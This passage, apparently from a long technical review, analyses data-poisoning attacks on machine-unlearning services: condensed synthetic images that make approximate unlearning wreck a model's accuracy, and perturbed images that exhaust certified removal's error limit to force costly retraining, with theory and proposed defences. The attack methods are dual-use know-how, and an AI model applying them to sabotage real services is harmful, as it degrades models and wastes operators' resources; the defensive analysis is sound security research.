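Ma and colleagues did not test a detector for synthetic images. The developer could build one by condensing its own data and training a classifier to distinguish the results from photographs, since it holds the full training set and the condensation method is public. An attacker might respond by adding a term to the search that keeps the images looking natural, which might weaken the attack.

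The paper also does not report whether people could spot the images. The distribution matching formula rewards matching features, and nothing in it makes an image look like a photograph. Human inspection might therefore be effective, at least for small contributions.

Condensation starts from real images, so a synthetic image could still resemble the photograph it came from. If the training data also includes that photograph, a search for near-duplicates might find the pair. The search would be less useful against an attacker who condensed a different dataset.

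The developer could also look for records with unusual influence on the model. Tran and colleagues mention influence functions, which estimate how a model would change without a given record, as a possible way to detect poisoning that lowers accuracy. But the synthetic images hardly changed the model's accuracy when added to a full training set, so a check based only on accuracy could miss them. The developer would learn more by using the service's own unlearning method to remove one contributor's records from a copy of the model and measuring the damage.

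The low outlier scores might themselves be a clue. Many ordinary photographs also score low, so flagging every low-scoring image would produce far too many false alarms. But a developer that knows which account supplied each image can examine all of an account's scores together. If 100 images from one account all scored below the median for their classes, chance would be an implausible explanation. An honest contributor with very typical photographs could also produce this pattern, so it would justify a closer look but not an accusation.

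### Redefining poisoned data

Ma and colleagues propose that services offering unlearning use a different definition of poisoned data, one that covers data that is "normal but costly to unlearn". The service would monitor each deletion and alert an administrator if the cost was much higher than usual. The administrator would then examine the records offline.

A developer can look for ordinary poisoning before releasing the model, but the proposed definition depends on what happens when data is deleted. Applying it earlier would require simulating a deletion request for each contribution and repeating the test whenever the model or unlearning method changed. The same record could count as poisoned under gradient ascent but not under full retraining.

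Intent is also not part of the definition. Unlearning an honest person's records could degrade the model, and the service's choice of a fragile method does not remove a right to erasure. The word "poisoned" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the contributor did something wrong. Ma and colleagues ask only for an investigation, which avoids automatic refusals, but they do not say how severe the degradation must be to trigger the alert or test how often ordinary requests would trigger it.

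They suggest a second safeguard that does not depend on the definition. The service would keep a validation set of labelled examples outside the training data and measure the model's accuracy on it after each deletion. This would catch a large overall drop in accuracy whether the deleted records were malicious or unusual, or the unlearning method handled them badly.

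## Why accuracy falls when retraining would preserve it

Ma and colleagues argue that their attack works because condensed images contain more information than ordinary ones, so a model that unlearns them "inevitably largely loses its utility". As evidence, they report that networks trained on a few condensed images alone were more accurate than networks trained on the same number of ordinary images. For the case where the attacker condenses a different dataset, they also compared models trained with and without the attacker's images. Leaving out the condensed images changed the loss on those images more than leaving out ordinary images changed the loss on the ordinary ones.

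The first result shows what a network learns when trained only on the synthetic images, and the second shows how well a model fits those images. Neither measures how much worse the model would be on other people's images if the attacker had never contributed. Measuring that requires training a model without the synthetic images.

### Training without the synthetic images

Ma and colleagues trained such models to show that the attacker's data does no harm before it is deleted. The figures are test accuracy in per cent.

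| Dataset | Trained with the synthetic images | Trained without them | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 99.06 | 98.69 | −0.37 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.56 | 93.59 | +0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.52 | 89.72 | +0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.38 | 64.11 | −0.27 |
| MNIST-M | 98.57 | 98.61 | +0.04 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 77.67 | 74.00 | −3.67 |

Exact unlearning would produce the same models as those in the third column, because retraining on the retain set means training without the attacker's images. On CIFAR-10, it would therefore not have lowered accuracy, whereas the four approximate methods lowered it by 20 to 79 points. The gap on Tiny-ImageNet is probably due to chance, because the two models trained with synthetic images differed by almost as much.

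So the harm comes almost entirely from the approximate methods, not from missing information. This is an inference from the tables, since Ma and colleagues did not test retraining as an unlearning method and reported only one result per setting. But they list this attack as effective against approximate but not exact unlearning in their comparison of attacks.

The way the attacker makes the images also suggests that retraining would preserve accuracy. If the attacker condenses all or part of the training data, the synthetic images only summarise original photographs that stay in the retain set, so deleting them removes no information. An attack that lowers accuracy even after retraining must delete records containing information that the retain set lacks, and the synthetic images could contain such information only if the attacker condensed a different dataset.

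Ma and colleagues also unlearned the images from the small networks they had trained on one image per class. They present the results as support for the information explanation, but the unlearning methods lowered accuracy further than retraining would have. With no images left, retraining produces an untrained network, which is right about 10% of the time on ten classes. If the reported declines are in percentage points, both CIFAR-10 networks ended far below that. The network trained on condensed images started at about 28% and lost between 26.3 and 27.4 points, ending below 2%. The network trained on ordinary images fell from 13% to between about 1% and 2%. The condensed images produced the larger drop only because their network started higher.

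### A model with two weights

A model with two weights, u and v, shows how unlearning can destroy something that retraining would keep. The right value for both is 1, and training has brought both to 0.99. Every ordinary record depends only on u and has the loss ½(1 − u)². The gradient is −(1 − u), so a gradient-ascent step with τ = 0.5 gives

u ← u − 0.5 (1 − u)

Each step multiplies the gap between the weight and its target by 1.5.

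| Ascent steps | Gap | Weight |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 1.30 | −0.30 |

Suppose the service takes ten steps to forget one record. If that record uses u, the model's output for every ordinary record falls from 0.99 to 0.42, and the loss on each grows more than 3,000-fold. If it uses v instead, v falls to 0.42 and no ordinary record is affected.

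Retraining would leave u at about 0.99 in both cases, because the model would still learn u from the ordinary records. When only the forgotten record used v, retraining would leave v at its random starting value. Gradient ascent doesn't return v to that value, but predictions for the other records don't depend on v.

The result is the reverse of what the information explanation predicts. Unlearning the record that used u caused all the damage, although that record added no information beyond what the other records provided. The record that used v was the model's only source of information about v, yet unlearning it did not harm anyone else.

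In the earlier example with the records 2, 4 and 12, gradient ascent on the 12 moved the model towards the retrained answer, at least with a small enough step. The 12 had been pulling the estimate away from the other two records, so reversing its pull moved the estimate closer to them. In the two-weight model, however, the forgotten record and the ordinary ones all pull u towards 1, so reversing the forgotten record's pull worsens the fit to the ordinary records from the first step.

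Warnecke and colleagues' second-order update would do much better here. If 99 ordinary records and one forgotten record all use u, the Hessian for u is 100, so the update divides the step by 100 and the gap grows only from 0.01 to 0.0101. Yet in Ma and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 test, the second-order update did more damage than gradient ascent. A poor approximation of the inverse Hessian or repeated updates over several passes could explain this, but Ma and colleagues tested neither.

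Real networks differ from this model in several ways. An image affects nearly all of a network's weights to some degree, so no weight belongs to one kind of record. What matters is whether the gradients point in similar directions. For one small ascent step, the change in the loss on the retained data is approximately

τ g(F) · ∇L_R

The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. The product is positive when the forgotten and retained records would move the parameters in similar directions, and the step then makes the model worse on the retained records. It is near zero when the two gradients are unrelated. Both gradients change as the parameters move, so later steps can do harm even if the first one appears harmless.

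Damage also grows differently in a classifier. With squared error, the gradient keeps growing as the gap between prediction and target widens. With the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the correct label's score can't exceed 1, so the steps grow at first and then level off. Accuracy falls only when a wrong label's score overtakes the correct label's, so the damage can appear suddenly.

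Ordinary images also share weights with each other, but unlearning 100 of them by gradient ascent lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by only 0.13 points. Shared weights alone therefore don't explain the attack, and the synthetic images would have to overlap with the retained data much more than ordinary images do. This is plausible because images that match a class's average features could produce a gradient close to that of the whole class. Ma and colleagues suggest something similar when they say that ascent on these images changes "more crucial parameters", but they did not measure the directions of the gradients, which would test the idea directly.

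### When forgotten and retained records depend on each other

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, attribute the failures of gradient ascent to statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets. They study plain gradient ascent and descent-ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.

Their simplest result concerns forget sets drawn at random. A retrained model has never seen the forgotten records, so they are like any other unseen records to it, and it should classify them about as accurately as a test set. If the forget set contains m records, the probability that the two accuracies differ by ε or more is at most

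2 exp(−2mε²)

For 100 images and a difference of 20 points, the bound is below 0.07%. A retrained CIFAR-10 model with a test accuracy of 90% should therefore get about 90 of 100 forgotten images right. A method that raises the loss until the model gets most of them wrong makes the model less accurate on those images than retraining would. The bound assumes that the training and test data come from the same source. It does not cover synthetic images, because the attacker does not draw them at random.

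The main theorem describes a case in which descent-ascent moves the model in the wrong direction. It assumes a linear classifier trained with an exponential loss, a simpler stand-in for the usual logistic loss, and a penalty of strength λ that discourages large weights. The data falls into groups that use separate weights, and all the records that use a given weight push it the same way by the same amount. Each trained weight w then satisfies

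w eʷ = s / λ

For the original model, s is the share of all training records that use the weight. For the retrained model, s is the share of retained records that use it. For descent-ascent, s is that share minus the share of forgotten records that use the weight.

Suppose there are 1,000 training records and a request to forget 100 of them. One weight matters for 200 of the 900 retained records and 10 of the 100 forgotten ones. The results below use λ = 0.1.

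| Model | s | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.210 | 0.88 |
| Retrained | 0.222 | 0.90 |
| Descent-ascent | 0.122 | 0.64 |

Retraining raises the weight slightly, because the records that use it now make up a larger share of the data. Descent-ascent lowers it considerably. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that, for a range of forget-set sizes, the two methods always move the weight in opposite directions. In this range, the records that use the weight make up a smaller share of the forgotten data than of the retained data, but not so small a share that subtracting it hardly matters. Early stopping can't help here, because even the first step moves the weight the wrong way. Leaving the model unchanged would be closer to retraining than running descent-ascent for any number of steps.

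If the forgotten records use the weight more often, retraining and descent-ascent both lower it, but descent-ascent can lower it far too much. If all 100 forgotten records used the weight, s would be negative and the weight would fall without limit. Stopping early could give the right value, but the method gives no way to tell when to stop. A request to delete condensed images is probably closer to this case, because condensation concentrates what the images of a class have in common.

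Repairing the model afterwards may not work either. In another example, 14 records lie at four positions on a line, and the service has to forget two of the four positive records at the last position. Descent-ascent cancels the influence of the other two, since they are identical to the forgotten ones. The model settles on a boundary that classifies 10 of the 12 retained records correctly, while retraining gets 11 right. Further training on the retained data can leave the model where it is, because the worse boundary is a local minimum of the loss, where every small change makes the fit worse.

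Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9. They compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones, using several kinds of forget set and many settings. Most runs either left the model almost unchanged or broke it. No run showed any sign of unlearning forget sets of highly influential images. On random images, some runs of gradient ascent came closer to the retrained models on the forget set but damaged the model considerably. The best results came on another influential set, where some runs of descent-ascent improved forgetting without breaking the model. Unlearning 0.2% of the data this way took about a quarter as much computation as full retraining.

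This is the closest available evidence that the choice of images matters more than whether they are synthetic. All these forget sets contained real photographs, and the researchers chose the influential ones by estimating how strongly each training image affects the model's other predictions. They offer the intuition, without proof, that such images lie along directions in which the model is most sensitive, so ascent shifts the decision boundary for many other images.

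The theorem applies only to simple linear classifiers, and Mavrothalassitis and colleagues leave networks with several layers to future work. They also exclude methods that do not aim to raise the loss on the forget set, such as certified unlearning. Their results therefore apply most directly to the drops in accuracy that Ma and colleagues found with gradient ascent, and less to the drops they found with the second-order update or amnesiac unlearning.

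### What a forget-only method cannot know

The two-weight model also shows that no step size lets a forget-only method match retraining in every case. Suppose training stops once u reaches 0.99, and a user asks the service to forget a record that uses u. Retraining without that record leaves u at 0.99 if 99 other records also use it, but at its starting value, perhaps 0, if no others do. A forget-only method receives the same model and the same record in both cases, so it must make the same update, which will fail to match retraining in at least one of them.

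Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove a theorem about this kind of collision, where two datasets produce the same model but retraining after the same deletion gives different results. In one of their examples, a program learns a threshold by returning the smallest positive record. A dataset with positive records at 3 and 4 and another with positive records at 3 and 90 both produce the threshold 3. After the record at 3 is deleted, retraining gives 4 for the first dataset and 90 for the second. An unlearning method given only the threshold and the record to forget could guess the midpoint, 47, but it would be off by 43 in both cases.

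The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The unlearning method is forget-only.
- Its guarantee must hold for every dataset and every request up to a given size.
- If asked to forget nothing, it must usually return a model close to the one it received. Without this condition, a method could satisfy the guarantee by always returning the same useless model.
- There are at least two datasets that produce the same model, or nearly the same, but lead to widely separated models when the service retrains without the same forget set.

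Under these assumptions, the method can't match retraining closely in every case. Radić and colleagues measure the mismatch by comparing the probabilities that unlearning and retraining assign to each possible model. In one version of their measure, the mismatch is the average ratio between these probabilities, and a perfect match has a ratio of 1. For two datasets that produce exactly the same model, the worst-case ratio is at least

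1 / (4u)

Here u is now the probability that a request to forget nothing moves the model by almost half the distance between the two retrained models. If u is 1%, the ratio is at least 25. A method with a smaller u is more dependable but has a worse guarantee.

Such collisions occur in common learning methods. The sets −10, −10, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 both have a median of 0, but deleting three zeros from each changes the medians to −10 and 10, respectively. Radić and colleagues show that for a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, deleting a single record can push the two retrained models arbitrarily far apart.

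A model can avoid the problem by storing more about its training data. Radić and colleagues prove in their second main theorem that the model must hold enough information to distinguish all the retrained models that future requests might require. For example, with 1,000 records and a threshold learner with a million possible positions, the threshold itself carries about 10 bits of information about the dataset in the case they analyse. Supporting exact unlearning of up to 100 records requires about 1,000 bits.

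These theorems limit how closely a method can match retraining, but they do not imply that accuracy must fall. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a method that ignored every request would have preserved the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy, though it would also have left in place any real influence that a person's data had on the model. The theorems also leave open whether large neural networks, which memorise much of their training data, already store what a forget-only method needs. Radić and colleagues think that existing successes depend on favourable circumstances, such as a benign request. An attacker who chooses the forget set can ensure that the request is not benign.

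The limits apply to gradient ascent and the first-order update, but not to the other two methods Ma and colleagues tested, which are not forget-only.

### Why amnesiac unlearning also harms ordinary deletions

Amnesiac unlearning does not raise the loss on the forget set, yet it did the most damage in the CIFAR-10 attack. It also damaged models when the request was ordinary, lowering test accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 17 points and training accuracy from 88.09% to 58.75%. The same kind of request lowered test accuracy from 64.11% to 49.90% in a model trained without any synthetic images, so the synthetic images elsewhere in the training data did not cause the drop.

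Because later updates depend on earlier ones, an early update takes credit for things that later records would also have taught. Suppose a weight starts at 0, its right value is 1, and three identical records each halve the remaining gap:

0 → 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.875

The updates are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. To forget the first record, amnesiac unlearning subtracts 0.5, which leaves the weight at 0.375. Retraining on the other two records would bring it to 0.75. Forgetting the third record gives exactly the same weight as retraining would, because no later update depended on that record.

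The same thing happens on a larger scale in a network. At the start of training, the network can learn general features such as edges and colours from almost any batch. If one batch were missing, it would learn the same features from the next ones. Subtracting the batch's update afterwards removes its contribution to those features, and no later batch replaces it. Ma and colleagues trained for 50 epochs, so each forgotten image contributed to 50 updates, starting in the first epoch.

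This could also explain why the harm varied by dataset. An ordinary request lowered accuracy by 0.02 points on MNIST, about 4 on Fashion-MNIST, 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and 17 on CIFAR-100. A network learns MNIST quickly, and its updates are small after that. It fits CIFAR-100 less well, so its updates probably stay large for longer, and subtracting them removes more. Ma and colleagues do not report the sizes of the updates for each dataset, so this explanation is a guess.

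The researchers examined which parts of an image the network relied on as they subtracted the updates. Its focus spread from the important parts of the object to more scattered areas, especially when they subtracted updates produced by training on synthetic images. They see this as evidence that the synthetic images had contributed valuable knowledge. But the control models, trained without those images, learned just as well from other images, so the synthetic images were replaceable even if they did contribute that knowledge.

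### Missing comparisons

Ma and colleagues could have compared the condensed images with 100 real photographs chosen by herding or by the influence scores that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used. If unlearning those photographs did similar damage, the cause would be their overlap with the retained data, and an attacker would only need to withdraw well-chosen genuine images. If it did much less, the damage would depend on something specific to condensed images that would still need explaining.

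Without tests of methods that use retained data, it is also unclear how much damage a short repair would undo. The two-weight model would recover almost immediately, since the ordinary records would pull u back to 1. Real networks may be harder to repair, given the local minimum in the example with 14 records. A useful experiment would repair the model on a few thousand retained images after each request and report the accuracy recovered and the computation used. It would also need to check that the repair did not restore the forgotten data's influence on the model.

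The third gap concerns when to stop. Ma and colleagues used the same settings for synthetic images as for ordinary ones, although Mavrothalassitis and colleagues note that different records seem to unlearn at different rates. The proof in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses a separate step size for each forgotten record. It expresses the trained parameters as a weighted sum of gradients, one per record, plus a small error, and sets the step to subtract the forgotten record's term. A record with zero weight needs no step. A service that applies one fixed step size to every request ignores these differences.

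A simpler rule would be to stop when the model's loss on the forgotten records reaches its loss on similar records it has never seen. In the two-weight model, a record that uses u already has the same loss as an unseen ordinary record, so the service would stop before taking a step and do no harm. But the rule requires comparable unseen records, and a service may have none for synthetic images. The rule can also end unlearning too soon. If the service compared the record that uses v with unseen ordinary records, it would again stop at once, and the model would keep everything it had learned from that record.

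## Why such data costs more to unlearn

Ma and colleagues also claim that condensed images cost more to unlearn than ordinary ones. "Cost" could mean the computing time a deletion takes, the size of the change that unlearning requires, or the accuracy the model loses. A deletion can be high on one of these measures and low on another. For instance, gradient ascent with a fixed number of steps takes the same time whether or not it ruins the model.

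### The size of the change

Ma and colleagues measure the size of the required change and call it the budget. The change is to the images, not to the model's parameters. Warnecke and colleagues' first-order update uses an altered copy of each forgotten record, and the budget is the total alteration needed for the model to treat the images as if it had never seen them. The calculation has four steps:

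1. Train a model on data that excludes both the synthetic images and a comparison set of ordinary images. Record this unexposed model's loss on each set.
2. Train another model on data that includes both sets.
3. Alter the images until the exposed model's loss on the altered copies matches the unexposed model's loss on the originals.
4. Add up the sizes of the alterations, separately for each set.

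If δᵢ is the alteration to image xᵢ, the budget is

Σᵢ |δᵢ|, with ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, θ_exposed) ≈ ℓ(xᵢ, θ_unexposed)

The synthetic images needed a considerably larger budget than the ordinary ones. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the wide range of image features in each one. The budget is meant to be the smallest sufficient change, but they describe the search only as matching the losses and mention no step that keeps the alterations small. The totals may therefore depend partly on where the search stopped.

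An image can have a large budget because the model learned a lot from it, or because the model's prediction is hard to disturb. Suppose the exposed model has a loss of 0.01 on an image and the unexposed model has a loss of 0.11. Closing the gap of 0.10 takes 2 units of alteration if each unit raises the exposed model's loss by 0.05, but 5 units if each raises it by only 0.02. Images near the centre of their class are often far from the decision boundary, so the synthetic images could have large budgets even if the model learned little from them.

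A larger budget doesn't make the first-order update take longer, because the update computes one gradient on the original image and one on the altered copy, however much they differ. Finding a larger alteration might take a longer search, but Ma and colleagues did not time it. In their attack experiments, they unlearned both kinds of image for the same number of passes, so those results don't compare computing times either. A service couldn't use the budget as a routine measure, because calculating it requires a model retrained without the data, which would make unlearning unnecessary.

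The test with one image per class doesn't show that condensed images take longer to unlearn either. Amnesiac unlearning reduced the accuracy of both CIFAR-10 networks to 0.8%, from 28.2% for the one trained on condensed images and 13.0% for the other. But each network had only ten images to forget, and if both trained for the same number of steps, the program subtracted the same number of updates from each.

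### What makes a record slow to unlearn

Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) measure computing time directly in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*. They unlearn by fine-tuning, training the existing model further on only the retained data. They count the epochs until the model is within 5% of a retrained one on measures such as accuracy on the forgotten images.

A record's privacy loss is a score meant to predict how long the record takes to unlearn. It is the sum, over all of training, of a quantity that grows with the size of the record's gradient. The score sets an upper limit on how much leaving the record out would change the probabilities of the possible trained models. Experiments on CIFAR-10, each repeated ten times, compared five forget sets of 1,000 images with different average scores. Sets with higher average scores took more epochs to unlearn.

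In theory, when training adds random noise at every step, the number of fine-tuning steps that guarantees unlearning of a single record grows slowly with the record's privacy loss, P. Once P is large, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to ln P. If raising P from 10 to 100 adds 50 steps, raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds only another 50. An attacker would therefore need a record with an enormous privacy loss to make fine-tuning very slow. This guarantee is less useful for requests to unlearn many records, because the available bounds for groups were too loose to distinguish easy forget sets from hard ones.

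Memorisation is a related measure. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses a score that compares two probabilities:

memorisation = Pr(correct | trained with the record) − Pr(correct | trained without it)

A model might recognise a picture of an unusual seaplane 95% of the time if it was trained on that picture but only 30% of the time otherwise, which gives the picture a memorisation score of 0.65. A picture of an ordinary airliner might score 0.01, because the model can learn to recognise it from pictures of other airliners. Records with high scores can be atypical examples that a model learns late in training, and unlearning them may take more steps.

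*On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (Doikov and Koloskova, 2026) gives a compatible theoretical result, proving that unlearning is a simple optimisation problem if the unlearned model still predicts the removed data well. Its fast method applies to linear models, including logistic regression.

By this reasoning, images condensed from the training data should be quick to unlearn, because a model retrained on the original photographs would probably still classify them correctly. Images condensed from a different dataset may be slower, because leaving them out changed the model's loss on them more than leaving out ordinary images changed its loss on those images. Ma and colleagues do not report memorisation scores or gradient sizes, so both predictions are untested.

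A record that is quick to unlearn properly can still be the most dangerous to unlearn by gradient ascent. In the previous section's two-weight model, that record was the one that shared a weight with the ordinary records.

Data that is harder to unlearn can also do more damage to the model when it is unlearned. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, predict how hard a text will be for a language model to forget by comparing the internal connections the model relies on for that text with those it relies on for texts already known to be easy or hard to forget. Averaged over four unlearning methods with unchanged settings, replacing the standard forget set with a hard one lowered the forgetting score from 57.8 to 43.7 and performance on retained data from 66.7 to 64.3. They suggest that hard texts are more entangled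 with the rest of what the model represents. Because the settings stayed the same, the experiment does not measure how much longer it would take to forget the hard texts completely.

### Certified removal and its error limit

An attacker can deliberately increase computing time if the service's unlearning method sometimes falls back on full retraining. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) demonstrates this against a method designed for linear classifiers such as logistic regression, from *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019). Certified removal uses the same e^ε condition as certified unlearning but also allows a small failure probability q.

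The method makes a fast correction to the parameters w:

w′ = w + H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the forgotten record's loss, and H is the Hessian of the loss on the retained records. In the earlier example with the records 2, 4 and 12, the trained parameter was 6 and the gradient on the 12 was −6. Each retained record adds 1 to the Hessian, so H = 2 and the correction gives 6 − 6/2 = 3, exactly the value that retraining gives. Guo and colleagues show that the correction is exact whenever the loss is a squared error, because the Hessian does not change as the parameters move. In logistic regression the Hessian does change, so the correction is slightly off.

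To judge how far the corrected model is from a retrained one, the service checks the gradient of the total loss on the retained data. A retrained model minimizes this loss, so its gradient is zero. Any gradient left after the correction is called the gradient residual, and its direction could reveal something about the deleted record. Guo and colleagues hide the residual by adding a random linear term to the loss during training. This term shifts the trained parameters unpredictably, which masks the residual as long as the residual is small enough.

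The service keeps a running total β, an upper limit on the size of the residual. If s = H⁻¹g is the correction for a request, it increases the total by

γ ‖X‖ ‖s‖ ‖Xs‖

X is the table of retained records, and γ limits how quickly the curvature of the loss can change. The correction appears twice in this product, so a record that moves the parameters twice as far in the same direction adds four times as much. The service must retrain when β exceeds

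σε / √(2 ln(3/(2q)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In most of Marchant and colleagues' experiments, σ = 10, ε = 1 and q = 0.0001, which gives a limit of about 2.28. Beyond it, the noise may no longer hide the accumulated error, and the guarantee fails. Retraining resets the total to zero, but Guo and colleagues found it about a thousand times slower than a fast correction.

### Using up the limit

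The attacker wants to contribute records whose deletion adds as much as possible to β. Marchant and colleagues start with genuine images, keep the correct labels, and adjust the pixels to increase either the formula above or a simpler substitute. After each adjustment, their program brings the image back within a fixed distance of the original so that it still looks normal. In the main experiments, they limited the total change to 5% of the change needed to turn every pixel from black to white.

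The attacker contributes the altered images before training and later requests their deletion one at a time. The files in the requests are identical to the ones contributed, so they would pass a hash check.

Marchant and colleagues ran each simulation 100 times, with poisoned records making up less than 1% of the training data. The table shows how many requests the service handled with fast corrections before it first had to retrain, and the share of requests that triggered retraining over a longer run of 500. Binary-MNIST contains only the digits 3 and 8, and the activity data are sensor readings of people moving.

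| Dataset | Requests before retraining: ordinary | Requests before retraining: attack | Share causing retraining: ordinary | Share causing retraining: attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 71.6 | 18.5 | 1.27% | 4.43% |
| Binary-MNIST | 132 | 8.15 | 0.66% | 7.69% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 119 | 38.9 | 0.78% | 2.18% |
| Activity data | 42.2 | 8.95 | 2.37% | 9.37% |

On Binary-MNIST, unlearning a poisoned record used up about 16 times as much of the limit as unlearning an ordinary one. The amount used grows with the square of the correction's length, so a correction only about four times as long would explain the difference if its direction has no effect.

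These figures count retrainings, but they can be roughly converted to computing time because a fast correction is about a thousand times faster than a retraining. On Binary-MNIST, the longer run of 500 ordinary requests would take about as much computing as 3.8 full retrainings, including the fast corrections. The attack raises this to about 39, roughly ten times as much. Retraining for every request would take 500 retrainings, so certified removal still needs less than a tenth of that computing under attack.

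With some settings, unlearning poisoned data saves no computation over retraining in the short run. With less noise and a weaker penalty on large weights, the service handled an average of 5.8 ordinary requests before retraining, but the first poisoned request triggered retraining. A stronger penalty let it handle 512 poisoned requests but lowered accuracy on Binary-MNIST by about 3 percentage points before any deletion.

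The attacker needs little time or inside knowledge. Simplifying the objective cut the time to prepare the images from 39 seconds to about 9 and weakened the attack only slightly. Images prepared with similar data were about as effective as those prepared with the actual training data, though the attacker did know which type of model the service used. Less visible alterations weakened the attack, and with a tenth of the usual pixel change, the service handled 72 requests before retraining instead of 8.

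The attack works because how much work the service does depends on the data. Marchant and colleagues point out that the attack cannot slow methods that run a fixed number of iterations, although poisoned records might cause those methods to erase data incompletely or produce an unpredictable model. Warnecke and colleagues use a similar residual limit to certify updates, so a service that adopted their certified version and retrained whenever it reached the limit could face the same slowdown.

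More accurate corrections could use up the limit more slowly. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that when a logistic model has four times as many parameters and proportionally more data, the error after one correction halves and the error after two falls to an eighth. A second correction adds time to every request, but far less than retraining would.

### An alarm for unusual cost

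Ma and colleagues propose an alarm that would go off when a record takes unusually many resources to unlearn, or when the record's own loss changes by an unusually large amount.

Monitoring computing time would not catch Ma and colleagues' attack under fixed settings, because the program makes the same number of passes for every request. Checking a record's own loss may not detect the damage either. In the two-weight model, ten steps of gradient ascent changed the loss by the same amount for the record that shared a weight and the record that did not, but only deleting the one that shared a weight harmed other people's predictions. In practice, synthetic images might show a larger change in loss than ordinary ones, but Ma and colleagues did not test an alarm based on it.

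The alarm is better suited to Marchant and colleagues' attack. A service that uses certified removal already calculates how much each request adds to β, so it could flag a record that adds 16 times the average amount before retraining begins. It would need to total these amounts across requests and related accounts, since an attacker can open fake accounts and submit records one at a time.

Honest requests will also set off the alarm. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, ten of them malicious, and sets the alarm to catch all ten along with the 1% of honest requests that take the most resources to unlearn. It will flag about 100 honest requests, so only one flagged request in eleven will be malicious. The 1% is an assumption, since Ma and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. A higher threshold would flag fewer honest requests but could miss attackers whose records take only moderate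 resources to unlearn.

Some of these people will be easy to mistake for attackers. Marchant and colleagues warn that a filter for highly influential records would also remove clean ones, because some clean records naturally have a large influence. A person with an unusual face or a rare illness may contribute a record that the model can only memorise. That person may also have a stronger privacy reason to ask for deletion, because a memorised record can make it easier to tell that someone's data was used. There may also be no clear boundary between normal and suspicious levels of difficulty in unlearning. In the standard set of author profiles that Cheng and colleagues studied, the texts to be forgotten covered the whole range of difficulty.

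A service could plan better by estimating how much work each deletion will take. Sepahvand and colleagues found that simple measures, such as the size of a record's gradient at one point midway through training, correlate strongly with their estimate of the record's privacy loss. A service could save these measures during training, then schedule more unlearning steps in advance for records that score high. This would help an honest person with an unusual record get a proper deletion instead of an investigation.

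### Testing accuracy before release

The service can keep a damaged model from reaching users by running Ma and colleagues' other check, which tests the new model's accuracy on held-out data, before release. This check also takes little compute, since the model runs only once on each example.

A limit on how far a request may lower accuracy would have caught the attack under most of the unlearning methods tested. In tests on full training sets with gradient ascent and the first- and second-order updates, a single ordinary request lowered test accuracy by at most 3.7 points, while the attack always lowered it by at least 8.6. A limit of 6 points would have separated every attack from every ordinary request in these tests. With 1,000 held-out images and a model that is 90% accurate, the sampling error is about 1 point, so a drop of 6 points is unlikely to be chance.

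The same limit would not work for amnesiac unlearning. Ordinary requests lowered accuracy by up to 20.5 points on CIFAR-100, while the mildest attack, on MNIST-M, lowered it by 16. A service using this method would have to set a separate limit for each model, and might do better to choose another method.

Real requests made in good faith may also do more harm than these random ones, for example if a group of authors withdraws its novels together. The test would flag such a request, but it wouldn't show whether anyone intended the harm.

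To stay below the limit, an attacker could spread the damage over several requests, each lowering accuracy by 2 or 3 points. The service can guard against this by comparing each new model with the last fully trained one as well as the previous one. It also needs to check each class separately, because overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class, such as apples in Hu and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-100.

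The accuracy test would miss Marchant and colleagues' attack, because their poisoned records left the trained model's accuracy almost unchanged and certified removal keeps the unlearned model close to a retrained one. The accuracy and computation alarms therefore complement each other, provided that the service measures computation in a way that suits its unlearning method.

### What the service does after an alarm

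The deletion request still stands after an alarm. If the requester has a right to erasure, the service can withhold the damaged model but can't keep using the old one indefinitely, because it still contains whatever it learned from the data. The service could return to the old parameters and try again with smaller steps, or train the damaged model on some of the retained data to repair it. Either approach might restore accuracy, but the service would also have to check that the resulting model had forgotten the records.

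Retraining is the more dependable remedy for Ma and colleagues' images, since models trained without them were about as accurate. But if the service fully retrains after every failed accuracy test, an attacker can submit condensed images in many small requests and force it to retrain repeatedly. The test would protect users from a worse model, but the attack would still strain the service's computing budget.

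The service can limit this expense by batching requests. Guo and colleagues note that deletion may not always have to happen immediately, and their method can remove many records in one correction. A service could collect the requests that fail its accuracy test and retrain once without the records they cover. Monthly retraining might be frequent enough for the GDPR's usual one-month deadline, although erasure must also happen without undue delay. The service would then retrain for these requests at most 12 times a year, however many the attacker sent, and SISA training would reduce the computation each time if the deleted records were in only a few shards.

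## Attacks that work even when the service retrains

Retraining from scratch would probably defeat the condensed-image attack. It gives less protection when the deleted records contained something the retain set lacks, or when they masked the effect of other records. An attacker can create either situation with deletion requests that pass a hash check, and the model is then damaged even if the service retrains it correctly.

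### Choosing which records to delete

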